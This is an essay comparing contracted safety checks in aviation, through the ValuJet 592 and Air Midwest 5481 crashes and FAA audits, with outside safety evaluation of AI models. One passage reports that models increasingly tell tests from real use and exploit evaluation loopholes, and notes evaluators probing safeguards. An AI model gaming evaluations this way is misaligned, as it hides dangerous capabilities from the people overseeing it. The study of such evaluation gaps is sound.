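# Subcontracted safety work in aviation and nuclear power as a precedent for outside evaluation of AI safety

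## Who does the work, who checks it and who answers for it

Airlines and nuclear power companies buy a large part of their safety work from other firms. Outside mechanics overhaul engines, outside inspectors examine welds, and consultants write the assessments a company relies on when it declares a system safe enough to run. Both industries have worked this way for decades, and accident inquiries, government audits and court cases record the results. More recently, companies that build advanced AI have begun to let outside organisations test their models for dangerous abilities and review how they manage risk. The same questions arise in all three industries: who answers for safety work after a company has delegated it, who oversees the firm that does it, and what keeps the work reliable. It is unclear how far the lessons from aircraft and reactors apply to AI models.

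### Operator, contractor and regulator

The operator, an airline or the licensee of a nuclear plant, is the company that runs the hazardous system and is legally responsible for it. A contractor is a separate firm that the operator hires to do part of the safety work. A subcontractor is a firm that a contractor hires in turn, and each level in this chain of contracts is a tier. The regulator is a public body that oversees them all and can grant or withdraw the operator's permission to run the system. For US airlines, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

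The operator pays and instructs the contractor, and each contractor does the same with its subcontractors. Records of the finished work go back up the chain. The regulator's authority comes from law, not from these contracts. In US aviation, it applies to contractors directly, because the FAA certifies repair stations, the firms that maintain other companies' aircraft.

The regulator's knowledge depends on the firms' reports and its own inspectors' visits. In February 2026, Yamat (2026) reported that a government audit had found that short staffing, high turnover and some improper use of virtual inspections had hindered the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines. The agency also does without a figure that would seem basic, the amount of critical maintenance each airline sends to repair stations. *Aviation Safety* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which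 audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FAA take this amount into account. The FAA disagreed, and in March 2026 it told GAO that it still disagreed because it considers volume too subjective to indicate risk.

Retained responsibility is the rule that an operator may delegate safety work but still answers for it. The operator is therefore also responsible for a contractor's mistake, however many tiers of contract separate them.

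The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* makes an airline "primarily responsible" for the airworthiness and maintenance of its aircraft, even when it hires someone else to do the maintenance. Nuclear regulators hold their licensees to the same principle. The word "primarily" in the aviation rule allows others to be responsible too. In comments on draft FAA guidance, the repair stations' trade association, ARSA, argued that the airline is responsible for ensuring that the work follows its programme, and the repair station for performing it.

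Safety work can be delegated in several ways. In contracted repair, an operator hires a contractor to do the work, such as stripping an engine or replacing a pump. In contracted checking, the contractor judges work or equipment that somebody else is responsible for. It may inspect a weld or review a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In delegated findings, the regulator, rather than the operator, delegates the work by letting employees of a company it oversees make official decisions on its behalf. For example, an engineer on a manufacturer's payroll can decide, for the state, that a design meets the rules.

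These arrangements fail in different ways. A bad repair introduces a new defect, which a later inspection may catch, whereas a bad check misses an existing defect and gives everyone a reason to stop looking for it. A bad delegated finding gives the regulator the same false reassurance, because the regulator takes the company's own judgement for an independent one.

### One jet, from work order to sign-off

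Suppose a US airline sends a jet to a repair station for a C-check, a detailed scheduled inspection and maintenance of the airframe. According to GAO, a C-check is due every 12 to 36 months and takes 1,000 to 15,000 hours of labour.

Before the jet arrives, the airline must make sure the station has the organisation, staff and equipment for the job. It must also give the FAA a list of its maintenance providers, with their addresses and the type of work each one does, and update it monthly. The two firms then settle terms in an airworthiness agreement. The FAA's guidance on these agreements, *Scope and Recommended Content for an Airworthiness Agreement* (2024), is not mandatory, but it is based on binding rules.

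The airline sends the relevant parts of its maintenance manual with the work order. The station must follow them under both the regulations for airlines and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating Rules* for repair stations. Airlines do not always like sharing their manuals. As the FAA notes, the same repair station often services a competitor's aircraft, so the agreement should specify how the station will handle confidential data.

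Once work begins, the airline must remain "directly in charge" of it. Its representative must be available when a decision is needed but does not have to watch every mechanic. One airline told GAO that it keeps its own quality staff at the repair station.

Suppose the mechanics find a badly worn actuator, the device that moves one of the control surfaces on the tail, and want to send it to a specialist workshop. The FAA advises that the agreement should require the airline's approval first, and the airline's oversight must also cover the workshop. If the workshop holds no FAA certificate, the repair station must stay in charge of the job and verify the result by test or inspection before it approves the part. If the wear amounts to a serious defect, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the station to report it to the FAA within 96 hours.

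The repaired actuator comes back and a mechanic fits it. The airline's manual lists the job as a required inspection because a mistake could endanger the aircraft. The mechanic who fitted the part may not inspect it, and the inspector works under an inspection unit that the firm keeps separate from the maintenance staff. A hangar manager with a delivery date to meet cannot overrule a rejection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only supervisors in the inspection unit and whoever has overall charge of both inspection and maintenance can do that.

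Sign-off comes in two stages. First, the repair station's inspector examines the finished work, and the station certifies on a maintenance release that the aircraft is airworthy as far as that work goes, with a copy to the airline. Second, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness release or aircraft log entry* (2010), the airline may not operate the aircraft after maintenance without one of those two documents. According to the rest of the rule, reproduced on the aviation website RisingUp, an authorised mechanic or repairman signs the document, certifying among other things that the aircraft is in condition for safe operation as far as the work is concerned. If the document is a release form, the pilot in command receives a copy.

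The airline can train and authorise the repair station's staff to give that last signature. One contractor employee may therefore do the work, another inspect it and a third release the aircraft, without any airline employee taking part, and the airline still answers for the result. It relies on monitoring over time, and the rules require it to have a system of continuing surveillance that covers contracted work. The FAA advises airlines to focus their audits on work in progress, to see whether mechanics follow the manual. The same guidance allows an airline to skip on-site audits of some contractors if its risk assessment supports that. The FAA may itself inspect a repair station at any time.

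### Why operators buy in safety work

US airlines routinely contract out maintenance. GAO found that contractors received between 58 and 64 percent of annual maintenance spending across 28 US passenger airlines from 2010 to 2014. Airlines did most of the light overnight work themselves and contracted out much of the heavy airframe, engine and component work.

Representatives of all ten airlines that GAO interviewed gave cost as a reason for contracting out maintenance, and labour is cheaper in some of the countries where repair stations operate. But much of the saving comes from scale. A single airline does not have enough broken components of one type to keep a specialist workshop busy, whereas a firm that repairs them for many airlines can justify the equipment and gets far more practice. Demand for maintenance is also uneven. One airline with a summer peak schedules much of its heavy maintenance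 for the winter, and a hangar large enough for that season would stand partly idle for the rest of the year.

Outsourcing maintenance need not make flying less safe, and specialisation may well make it safer. The mechanics' unions disagreed, telling GAO that cost drives the decision to outsource, that repair stations employ less experienced mechanics with fewer certificates, and that quality had fallen as a result. Figures from December 2014 support part of the complaint. About 37 percent of maintenance workers at US repair stations held an FAA mechanic's certificate, compared with under 5 percent at foreign stations. But US rules do not require staff at foreign stations to hold the certificate, so lacking one is little evidence of lower skill. Both the airlines and the unions had an interest in the answer they gave. The quality of maintenance probably depends less on who employs the mechanic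 than on whether the airline knows enough, and checks often enough, to notice poor work.

### Testing an AI model from outside

In AI, the operator's counterpart is the developer, which trains the model and usually runs it too. The terminology is not yet settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations operating them. It defines verification more narrowly, as confirming that a specific claim is true. An AI safety evaluation is an evaluation aimed at serious harm, and an external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims and practices. Some external evaluators are government bodies, and others are private non-profits or companies.

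Many evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute's account of its first year or so of testing, describes several ways of doing this. Staff put sets of questions to a model and have another model mark the answers against experts' criteria. They also give a model software tools and ask it to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Specialists probe the model by hand, and some studies compare how people perform a task with AI help and with existing tools such as internet search. The quickest automated round takes one to two weeks, including the report, and the most thorough takes several weeks of testing.

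Other evaluations test safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, by trying to get round them. Others look for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend or deceives the people using it. Some reviews examine the company itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing only the models is not enough, because harm can also come from poor information security, weak decision-making about safety, or a model that the company uses internally and never releases.

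An inspector who measures a crack in a turbine blade compares its length with a limit in the manual. The blade does not change between the measurement and the flight, and a second inspector with the same instrument should get about the same number. AI evaluations have few of these advantages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that evaluations of dangerous capabilities lack technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare, and that a model's output unavoidably varies even when a tester repeats the same test.

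A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may be unable to do the task or the tester may not have found the prompt, tools or extra training that would have brought the ability out. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match the most a determined user might achieve, and it considered the science too young to certify any system as safe. Unlike a turbine blade, a model can also behave differently when it is being inspected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has since found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

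AI evaluation results also go out of date quickly. Engineers can roughly predict how fast an aircraft wears, so C-checks can be done at set intervals. But a developer may change a model or the software around it at any time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Outside evaluators of AI also work on different terms from an inspector whose rejection the hangar manager cannot overrule, or a regulator who can walk in on any day. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically give outsiders access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

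Outside AI evaluation is fairly similar to contracted checking in aviation and nuclear power, and less like contracted repair, because the evaluator does not fix the model. When government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems before release, the developers dealt with those problems. The main exception is what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which a developer that lacks specialists such as biologists, or is short of staff during a busy period, brings in outsiders to extend its own testing. This is closer to hiring extra mechanics, although the outsiders still test the model rather than repair it. The history of repair contractors is useful for what it shows about supervision, but the closer precedents are inspections and safety assessments that missed problems they should have found. An evaluator that misses a dangerous ability leaves the model as dangerous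 as before and makes the developer more willing to release it.

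## ValuJet flight 592 and its maintenance contractor, 1996

On 11 May 1996 a DC-9 belonging to ValuJet, a low-fare airline, crashed into the Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. A fire had started in a cargo hold, among old safety equipment that a maintenance contractor had removed from other ValuJet aircraft and was returning to the airline. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US air accidents but has no regulatory power. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) divides the blame among the contractor, ValuJet and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

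ValuJet had grown from two aircraft to 52 in two and a half years. It had contracts with 21 outside maintenance firms, including three for the heavy maintenance it could not do itself. One of those three was SabreTech, an FAA-certified repair station in Miami. In early 1996 SabreTech was refurbishing three MD-80 jets that ValuJet had just bought. It hired much of its workforce through labour suppliers and relied on them to check that their people were qualified. Of the 587 people who logged hours on the three jets, 442 worked for these suppliers.

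### From the cabin ceiling to the cargo hold

One of the jobs was to replace the oxygen generators on two of the jets. An oxygen generator is a small steel canister that feeds the masks above passengers' seats if the cabin loses pressure. A tug on a cord pulls out a pin, which releases a spring-loaded hammer. The hammer strikes a tiny explosive charge and starts a chemical reaction that gives off oxygen and can heat the outside of the canister to about 500°F (260°C). Most of the generators had passed their 12-year service life, but an expired generator still works. SabreTech removed about 144 of them, and only about six had already gone off.

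ValuJet supplied the instructions on work card 0069, which it had bought from the aircraft's manufacturer and had never used before. The card's second step was to put a shipping cap over the firing pin of any generator that had not been "expended". The card omitted the storage and disposal step in the manufacturer's manual, which required mechanics to discharge each old generator before getting rid of it. ValuJet's engineers could have added this step, as Alaska Airlines had done. Alaska's card for the same job required mechanics to discharge every generator they removed and treat it as hazardous waste.

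SabreTech had no caps in stock because its Miami hangar had never done this job. The contract appears to have made ValuJet responsible for supplying such unusual items, but SabreTech never asked for caps and ValuJet never checked whether there were any. One mechanic said he had raised the problem with a supervisor, who told him the company had no caps. The supervisor denied that anyone had mentioned it. The mechanics thought of using the caps from the new generators, but those had to stay on until a final test of the masks, so they taped down the cords or cut them off. The NTSB considered it very likely that caps would have prevented the accident.

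A mechanic then had to sign for the work on each jet. One of the two who signed knew the generators needed caps, and had seen generators go off, but did not check whether anyone had fitted the caps. The other had removed only about ten generators himself, and said his lead mechanic had told him to "go out there and sell this job". Both said they had been thinking about the airworthiness of the jet, which now had sound new generators. They were also under pressure. SabreTech had put its maintenance staff on seven-day weeks, one of the two described 12-hour shifts, and the company owed ValuJet $2,500 for each day a jet was late.

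An independent inspector might have caught the false entry, but ValuJet had not listed the job as a required inspection, so card 0069 had no space for an inspector's signature. A SabreTech inspector did sign a more general card for one of the jets, although he knew the caps were missing. He had told a lead mechanic, who assured him that the stores department would deal with it, but he never asked the department whether it had.

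The mechanics put green tags, which marked repairable parts, on most of the old generators. SabreTech's manual required red tags, which marked condemned parts and which an inspector had to complete. The mechanics wrote reasons such as "out of date" on the tags, but the stock clerk who later packed the generators did not read them. He thought green meant "unserviceable" and assumed the canisters were empty. The NTSB concluded that the wrong colour probably made no difference, because the clerk was used to returning both kinds of part to the customer.

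The generators sat on a rack in the hangar for weeks. By early May most of them were in five cardboard boxes on the floor of the area where SabreTech kept ValuJet's property. The mechanic who said he had asked about caps carried three of the boxes there but told nobody in the department what was in them. SabreTech, unlike most large repair stations, had no procedure requiring him to. The old generators also lacked the heat warning that the manufacturer had printed on newer ones.

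ValuJet still had a chance to find the oxygen generators before they were shipped. The contract required SabreTech to keep removed parts until the airline authorised their disposal in writing, and SabreTech's director of logistics expected someone from ValuJet to come on 9 or 10 May and decide what to do with them. ValuJet put off scheduling the visit until 13 May. Meanwhile, a potential customer was due to inspect the premises, and the director told his staff to clear the floor. The stock clerk offered to pack the boxes for Atlanta and said the director had agreed, but the director denied this.

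The clerk laid the generators end to end, covered them with bubble wrap, sealed the boxes and labelled them "aircraft parts". He had no training in sending hazardous goods by air. He asked a colleague to write "Oxygen Canisters - Empty" on the shipping ticket. The colleague, who had not seen inside the boxes, shortened "Oxygen" to "Oxy" and put "Empty" in quotation marks.

On 11 May a SabreTech driver delivered the boxes, with three aircraft tyres, to ValuJet's staff at the airport. ValuJet had no authority to carry hazardous cargo and had trained its ramp agents and pilots to recognise it. The lead ramp agent showed the ticket to the first officer and asked him to approve loading the boxes. According to the agent, they did not discuss the word "Empty". Either of them could have opened a box or refused the load. The NTSB found their decision reasonable, since the boxes had no hazard labels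 and the two men may have pictured ordinary oxygen cylinders. The pilot and journalist William Langewiesche (1998) was less forgiving in *The lessons of ValuJet 592*, an article for The Atlantic, pointing out that even a spent generator contains toxic residue, so ValuJet could not legally have carried the boxes even if the ticket had been right. He was correct, but only someone who knew what the canisters were would have realised this.

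The ramp agents stacked the boxes loosely on and around the tyres. At least one generator went off sometime between loading and the take-off run. The hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher because it was designed to let a fire run out of air, but the generators supplied this fire with oxygen.

### ValuJet's people in the hangar

ValuJet had three technical representatives at SabreTech during the work. Two were consultants from different firms, so the airline had contracted out much of the oversight as well as the maintenance. The representatives were there to keep the project on schedule and within the contract, and to make "spot checks" on the quality of the work. The contract barred them from supervising SabreTech's staff. One handled planning and paperwork and did not normally go near the aircraft. Another started at seven in the morning and the other two at nine, but Langewiesche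 reports that the mechanics worked day and night. Every morning the representatives joined a conference call with ValuJet's head of heavy maintenance, and by one representative's account nobody brought up the caps.

One representative did notice the generators. He said that around 10 April he saw some without caps, warned the mechanics that they were hazardous and asked for them to be disposed of with SabreTech's hazardous waste. He said it took more than three weeks, and conversations with an inspector, a supervisor and the project manager, before anyone moved the box. All three denied having those conversations. Even by his own account, he did not ask for caps and never found out where the box had gone.

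ValuJet had also audited SabreTech in February 1996, shortly before the mechanics started removing generators. The auditors used a standard checklist and noted that SabreTech had not displayed its certificate where the public could see it, that some spray bottles had inadequate labels, and that it kept poor records of scrapped parts with a limited life. The last finding was close to the problem that caused the crash. SabreTech had not replied in writing by the time of the accident, and ValuJet did not have to audit it again until April 1998.

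Nobody had told SabreTech's staff that ValuJet could not carry hazardous materials. Forty-five of them had taken a two-hour course on ValuJet's procedures and paperwork, but the course did not cover the subject. ValuJet's own staff were also confused about the rule. In April 1996 its maintenance department had issued instructions, without the necessary FAA approval, for shipping certain hazardous parts on the airline's own planes. The dispatcher on duty on the day of the crash believed that such shipments were allowed.

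The NTSB held that ValuJet should have overseen SabreTech as closely as it would its own mechanics. Three representatives were probably too few to meet that standard on a project involving hundreds of workers. But their duties mattered more than their number, because they mainly checked progress and paperwork, and the paperwork was false.

### What the FAA inspected

Between ValuJet's certification in October 1993 and the crash, the FAA carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of the airline and two larger team inspections. In February 1996 it also began a 120-day special inspection because of ValuJet's accidents, rapid growth and heavy use of contractors. None of the three larger inspections included a visit to SabreTech or either of the other heavy maintenance contractors before the crash. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for ValuJet started to inspect SabreTech in early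 1996, but left after a few hours to deal with a problem at another contractor.

The FAA inspector responsible for SabreTech said he visited every week to ten days. He was also responsible for 30 other certificate holders, 20 of them repair stations. The FAA's database was not required to link faults at a repair station to the airline whose aircraft it was working on, so the separate FAA inspector for ValuJet might never hear of them.

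Some FAA staff were worried about ValuJet. The manager of the Atlanta office, which oversaw the airline, asked for more inspectors, but his superiors refused because, according to a staffing model, he might already have too many in some areas. The model did not account for an airline growing that fast. In February 1996 a team at FAA headquarters recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to be certified again. Neither the Atlanta office nor ValuJet saw the team's report until after the crash, although a team member had told Atlanta the main concerns. The Atlanta office did stop ValuJet from expanding that February.

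Nine days after the crash, a five-person FAA team began a week-long inspection of SabreTech. The team found parts without tags, tools overdue for calibration and inspectors signing for work on DC-9s without training in the aircraft's systems. The NTSB thought the FAA might have discovered these problems earlier if it had watched SabreTech as closely as it watched ValuJet.

### How the NTSB divided the blame

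The NTSB named three probable causes, one for each organisation, and three contributing causes.

| | Probable cause | Contributing cause |
|---|---|---|
| SabreTech | Failed to prepare, package and identify the live generators properly | None listed separately |
| ValuJet | Failed to oversee its contract maintenance programme properly | Failed to make sure that its own and its contractors' staff knew it did not carry hazardous materials and had suitable training |
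| FAA | Failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in this type of cargo hold | Failed to monitor ValuJet's heavy maintenance and SabreTech adequately; failed to respond adequately to earlier generator fires |

The NTSB classed the FAA's poor supervision of the two companies as only a contributing cause. The FAA's main fault, in the NTSB's view, was failing to require fire detectors and extinguishers in cargo holds of this type. The NTSB had recommended them for all such holds in 1988, after a fire on an American Airlines flight, but the FAA replied in 1993 that they would cost more than they were worth. The FAA also knew of five earlier fires started by oxygen generators, one of which destroyed a DC-10 on the ground in Chicago in 1986. The NTSB concluded that flight 592 would probably not have crashed if the FAA had followed the 1988 recommendation.

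The investigation faulted ValuJet because the airline remained responsible for the maintenance it contracted out, but this did not excuse SabreTech. None of the findings amounts to legal guilt. The historian of science Galison explains that the conclusions of such inquiries are deliberately inadmissible in court, which gives investigators some independence from both the courts and the FAA.

### Grounding and prosecution

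ValuJet's president, Lewis Jordan, tried to blame SabreTech, according to Langewiesche, but the airline was still shut down. The FAA put 60 inspectors on a 30-day review of the company. On 18 June 1996 ValuJet agreed to stop flying and to pay $2 million towards the FAA's costs. It resumed flights on 30 September with a much smaller fleet, fewer contractors and more managers to oversee maintenance, and later became AirTran. SabreTech lost its customers and gave up its Miami repair licence in January 1997.

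The FAA also began requiring airlines to audit contractors that did substantial maintenance. Its own inspectors had to visit each one too, but officials told the NTSB that one visit would be enough. Government auditors were still criticising the agency's oversight of airline maintenance in 2026.

A federal grand jury indicted the contractor, SabreTech, and three of its employees, Daniel Gonzalez, Eugene Florence and Mario Valenzuela, on 24 counts. The charges ranged from conspiracy and false maintenance records to placing a destructive device on an aircraft. The grand jury did not indict ValuJet or its staff. In the appeal court's ruling, *United States of America versus SabreTech, Inc*, Judge Dubina (2001) noted that the government had never before indicted an aviation repair station.

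A jury convicted SabreTech in 1999 on eight counts of recklessly causing the transport of hazardous materials and one of wilfully failing to train its staff, according to *Oral Arguments Presented in SabreTech Appeal* (2001), a notice from the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The jury acquitted the company of conspiracy, making false statements, wilfully shipping hazardous materials and the destructive device charge. Gonzalez and Florence went free. Valenzuela had fled before the trial and was still a fugitive in 2001. The signed work cards were untrue, but to win a conviction on the false-statement charges, prosecutors had to prove that the defendants had made false statements knowingly and wilfully.

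The trial judge ordered SabreTech to pay a $2 million fine and about $9 million in restitution. In October 2001 the appeal court threw out the eight recklessness convictions because the recklessness offence applied only to rules issued under the Federal Aviation Act. The hazardous materials rules in the indictment came from a different statute, which punished only wilful violations. The court upheld the conviction for failing to train staff, reasoning that SabreTech had a manual on handling hazardous materials and so must have known about the rules. It sent that count back for resentencing and ruled out restitution. FreightWaves, a freight industry news outlet, reported that Florida had agreed to drop murder and manslaughter charges in a separate case.

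Dubina wrote that SabreTech's people had "committed mistakes, but they did not commit crimes". The only conviction that survived was for the company's failure to train its employees in handling hazardous materials, which began long before the boxes were packed. ValuJet had also failed to provide that training, but its penalty was losing its permission to fly.

### A system accident or neglected duties

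Langewiesche thought the search for culprits missed the point. He called the crash a "system accident", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow's theory concerns organisations whose parts interact unpredictably, with too little slack for anyone to step in once something goes wrong. He argued that small failures in them will occasionally combine into a disaster nobody could have foreseen. More rules may not help, because each added safeguard makes the system more complicated. Langewiesche noted that the oxygen generators were themselves safety devices, and that SabreTech had removed them to comply with a safety limit.

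William Langewiesche put much of the blame on language. The work card required tired mechanics to distinguish "expired" generators from ones that were not "expended", when most of the canisters were both expired and still live. Seventy-two people had logged time on the job, and in his account the two who signed for it were the ones who were slowest to leave when supervisors wanted signatures. He described the paperwork as part of a "pretend reality" of unreadable manuals and fictional checks that had little to do with what happened in the hangar.

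The NTSB has a better case than Langewiesche on why flight 592 crashed. The confusing wording of the instructions explains less than he suggests, because a mechanic and an inspector who signed for the work both admitted knowing that the generators needed caps. The crash also fits Perrow's theory poorly, as Langewiesche partly concedes. There was almost no time to act once the fire had started, but the generators had lain in the hangar for weeks before that, and any of a dozen people could have dealt with them. Langewiesche accepts that caps would have prevented the fire. Alaska Airlines had written clear instructions for the same job, and a smoke detector and extinguisher in the hold, an extra safeguard the FAA had rejected, would probably have saved the aircraft.

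Langewiesche is more convincing on why the checks failed. The NTSB was alarmed at how willingly SabreTech's mechanics and inspectors signed for work they knew was incomplete, so the false signatures were not the work of two unusually careless men. One of the board's remedies was to add a space for an inspector's signature to any work card that involves hazardous parts, even though an inspector had already signed for the job on one of the two jets, knowing that the caps were missing.

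## Air Midwest flight 5481 and the audits of US contract maintenance, 2003 to 2026

On 8 January 2003 a Beechcraft 1900D turboprop crashed about half a minute after taking off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing both pilots and all 19 passengers. The aircraft belonged to Air Midwest, a regional airline flying under the US Airways Express name. Two nights earlier a mechanic had adjusted the cables that move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose. Air Midwest listed this job as a required inspection, which ValuJet had not done for the removal of its oxygen generators, and an inspector stamped the form. The mechanic and the inspector worked for different contractors. The NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) traces the crash to their work and to the aircraft's loading.

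### Three companies in one hangar

Air Midwest, based in Wichita, Kansas, had 43 of these aircraft and contracted out all the hands-on maintenance. In July 2002 it opened a maintenance station at Huntington, West Virginia. It contracted the work there to Raytheon Aerospace, a separate company from the aircraft's manufacturer, Raytheon Aircraft. Raytheon Aerospace supplied a site manager, an inspector and a foreman, and got the mechanics from a subcontractor, Structural Modification and Repair Technicians (SMART), which recruited and paid them. Raytheon Aerospace was responsible for supervising the mechanics. Air Midwest's contract did not prohibit this subcontracting.

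The site manager estimated that SMART's mechanics stayed for about three months on average. The five working on the night of 6 January had been at Huntington for two to seven weeks, and none had completed the training for the check they were doing.

Under the contract, Air Midwest remained responsible for quality control and inspection. Its one employee at Huntington normally worked days, while the maintenance shift ran from about 10 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. He reviewed paperwork, joined conference calls and gave new staff a four-hour introduction to the airline's procedures. He told investigators he had "no authority over anybody". He had to take up mechanics' mistakes with Raytheon Aerospace's site manager, who also worked days. The inspector's reports went through two levels of Raytheon Aerospace management, in Florida and Mississippi, before they reached the airline's head of quality assurance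 in Kansas.

Air Midwest audited the Huntington station in November 2002. The auditor was satisfied with the training but wrote that the station needed two inspectors and two foremen and had only one of each. On 3 January 2003 the site manager replied that the maintenance staff had grown by 20 percent. Raytheon Aerospace had hired two more mechanics, but no inspector or foreman.

Three nights later the regular inspector was off duty, so the foreman stood in for him and a SMART mechanic stood in for the foreman. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), its letter to the FAA about the crash, this mechanic had not completed his own training on the Beechcraft 1900D.

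### Nine skipped steps

The mechanic working on the tail measured the tension of the elevator cables and found it too low. The maintenance manual covered tension adjustment only as part of a longer procedure for rigging the whole elevator system. Officials at Air Midwest and the manufacturer said they expected mechanics to carry out the whole procedure, but neither the manual nor the airline's work card included that instruction. The mechanic and the inspector discussed which steps to leave out, and the mechanic then skipped nine that applied to this aircraft. The inspector said he did not think the manufacturer wanted the full procedure for a tension adjustment, and that mechanics had not followed it before either.

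The adjustment left the elevator able to move only about 7 degrees nose-down, half what the manufacturer specified. One of the skipped steps, calibrating a sensor for the flight data recorder, would probably have exposed the mistake, because it required the mechanic to set the elevator at 14 degrees nose-down, which it could no longer reach. The mechanic thought the calibration was unnecessary, and the inspector thought the aircraft had no flight data recorder, although it was in plain view in the forward cargo compartment.

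Afterwards, the mechanic moved the controls through their range from the cockpit, but nobody stood at the tail to watch the elevator. The inspector moved the elevator by hand and judged its travel to be within limits, which the NTSB concluded was impossible. The pilots also tested the controls before the last flight. The recorder shows that the control column moved as far forward as it had before the maintenance, but the elevator stopped at half its proper travel, so the test probably felt normal to them.

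The inspector was also training the mechanic that night, because the mechanic had never done the full check before. The FAA banned inspectors from inspecting their own work, but not from training a mechanic on a job and then approving it. It investigated the inspector for doing this and decided in September 2003 that he had broken no rule. Even so, the inspection was not independent, because he had agreed on which steps to skip and was in effect checking his own decision. The NTSB asked the FAA to ban the practice.

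Under Air Midwest's manual, the foreman was responsible for arranging training, and someone other than the inspector should give it. The airline's site manager read the training records every day and knew from them that inspectors were giving most of the training. The inspector said the manager had never objected. The records were also unreliable. This mechanic's file showed completed training on the rudder, aileron and elevator cables, because Air Midwest counted training on one of the three procedures as training on all of them.

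### A tail-heavy aircraft

The aircraft made nine flights after the maintenance without any reported trouble. On the tenth, it was also loaded with its centre of gravity too far back. Engineers measure this position as a percentage of the wing's average width from front to back, and the limit for this aircraft was 40 percent. The pilots calculated 37.8 percent, but the NTSB later put the figure at about 45.5 percent and the total weight at almost 600 pounds over the limit.

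The pilots had followed the airline's approved method, which used average weights of 175 pounds for an adult in winter and 25 pounds for a checked bag. The people on this flight averaged 185 pounds, and one bag weighed 69 pounds. The FAA's guidance allowed these averages, and its inspector had approved Air Midwest's programme without testing them. After the crash, the FAA made operators of small airliners carry out a survey, which found that passengers weighed almost 21 pounds more on average than the guidance assumed. All 15 operators that used average weights had to raise some of them.

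Neither the elevator nor the loading would have caused the crash alone. In the NTSB's simulation, the pilots needed about 9.5 degrees of nose-down elevator to regain control, but they had only about 7. The most demanding of the nine earlier flights had needed between 6 and 6.5 degrees, close to the new limit, and nobody had noticed. On 27 December, before the maintenance, the same aircraft had flown safely with almost the same recorded weight and balance.

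Flight 5481 is therefore only partly a case about contracted maintenance. The faulty weights came from the airline and the regulator. Of the six contributing causes the NTSB listed, three concerned Air Midwest and two concerned the FAA. The remaining cause was the Raytheon Aerospace inspector's failure to notice the misrigged elevator. SMART, whose mechanic had made the adjustment, was not listed.

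### The airline's duty to keep watching

Since 1964 the FAA has required airlines to run a continuing analysis and surveillance system. The airline must monitor whether its maintenance and inspection programmes are working and correct any weakness, whoever does the work. It collects information from audits, inspections and mechanical failures, looks for causes, changes a procedure or the way people apply it, and checks whether the change has helped. This gives the airline a practical way to act on its responsibility for work it contracts out. Even an airline with no mechanics of its own can notice that a contractor's training records are incomplete, or that nobody follows a procedure as written.

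For more than two decades before the crash, the FAA's main guidance on these systems was less than a page long. The FAA issued a fuller version in March 2003, two months after the accident. In March 2001, FAA inspectors had found that Air Midwest was not doing the audits its own surveillance procedures required.

Between October 2000 and August 2002 the FAA wrote to Air Midwest repeatedly about its training records, training manual and audits. The airline rewrote the training manual several times before the FAA accepted it. In April 2002 the local FAA office said Air Midwest had to deal with these and other problems before it could change its routes. But the FAA official who approved route changes said his supervisor advised him not to hold them up. The supervisor told investigators that she could not remember the details, but that the airline had been willing to meet the FAA and essentially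 complied with the rules.

The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline visited Huntington in September 2002 and, according to the two site managers, watched part of a night shift. He did not speak to the mechanics, and he later said he had not known that third-party contractors were working there. The FAA could hardly judge whether Air Midwest was supervising SMART properly if its inspector did not know SMART was there.

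After the crash, the NTSB recommended that airlines have their own staff physically present for a substantial part of any required-inspection work that contractors do, and easy to reach the rest of the time. Air Midwest had already moved its site managers to the night shift in February 2003. This was an obvious improvement, but ValuJet had kept three representatives at its contractor and they did not prevent a disaster. A site manager on nights would also need the authority to stop a job and enough technical knowledge to ask why a mechanic was skipping steps.

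### Where the work went and where the inspectors went

Air Midwest was a small airline, but larger airlines were also outsourcing maintenance. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), who audits the FAA, tracked this in several reports, starting with *Review of Air Carriers' Use of Aircraft Repair Stations* (2003) and including *Air Carriers' Outsourcing of Aircraft Maintenance* (2008). The figures below measure different things, so they do not form a single series.

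| Period | Measure | Contracted out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Maintenance spending, nine major airlines | 37% | DOT Office of Inspector General |
| 2002 | Maintenance spending, the same airlines | 47% | DOT Office of Inspector General |
| 2007 | Maintenance spending, the same airlines | 64% | DOT Office of Inspector General |
| 2003 | Heavy airframe checks, a slightly different nine | 34% | DOT Office of Inspector General |
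| 2007 | Heavy airframe checks, the same airlines as in 2003 | 71% | DOT Office of Inspector General |
| 2010–2014 | Maintenance spending, 28 passenger airlines | 58–64% | GAO |

The 71 percent figure is probably too high for the whole industry, because the auditors left out American Airlines, the largest US carrier, which still did its own heavy maintenance.

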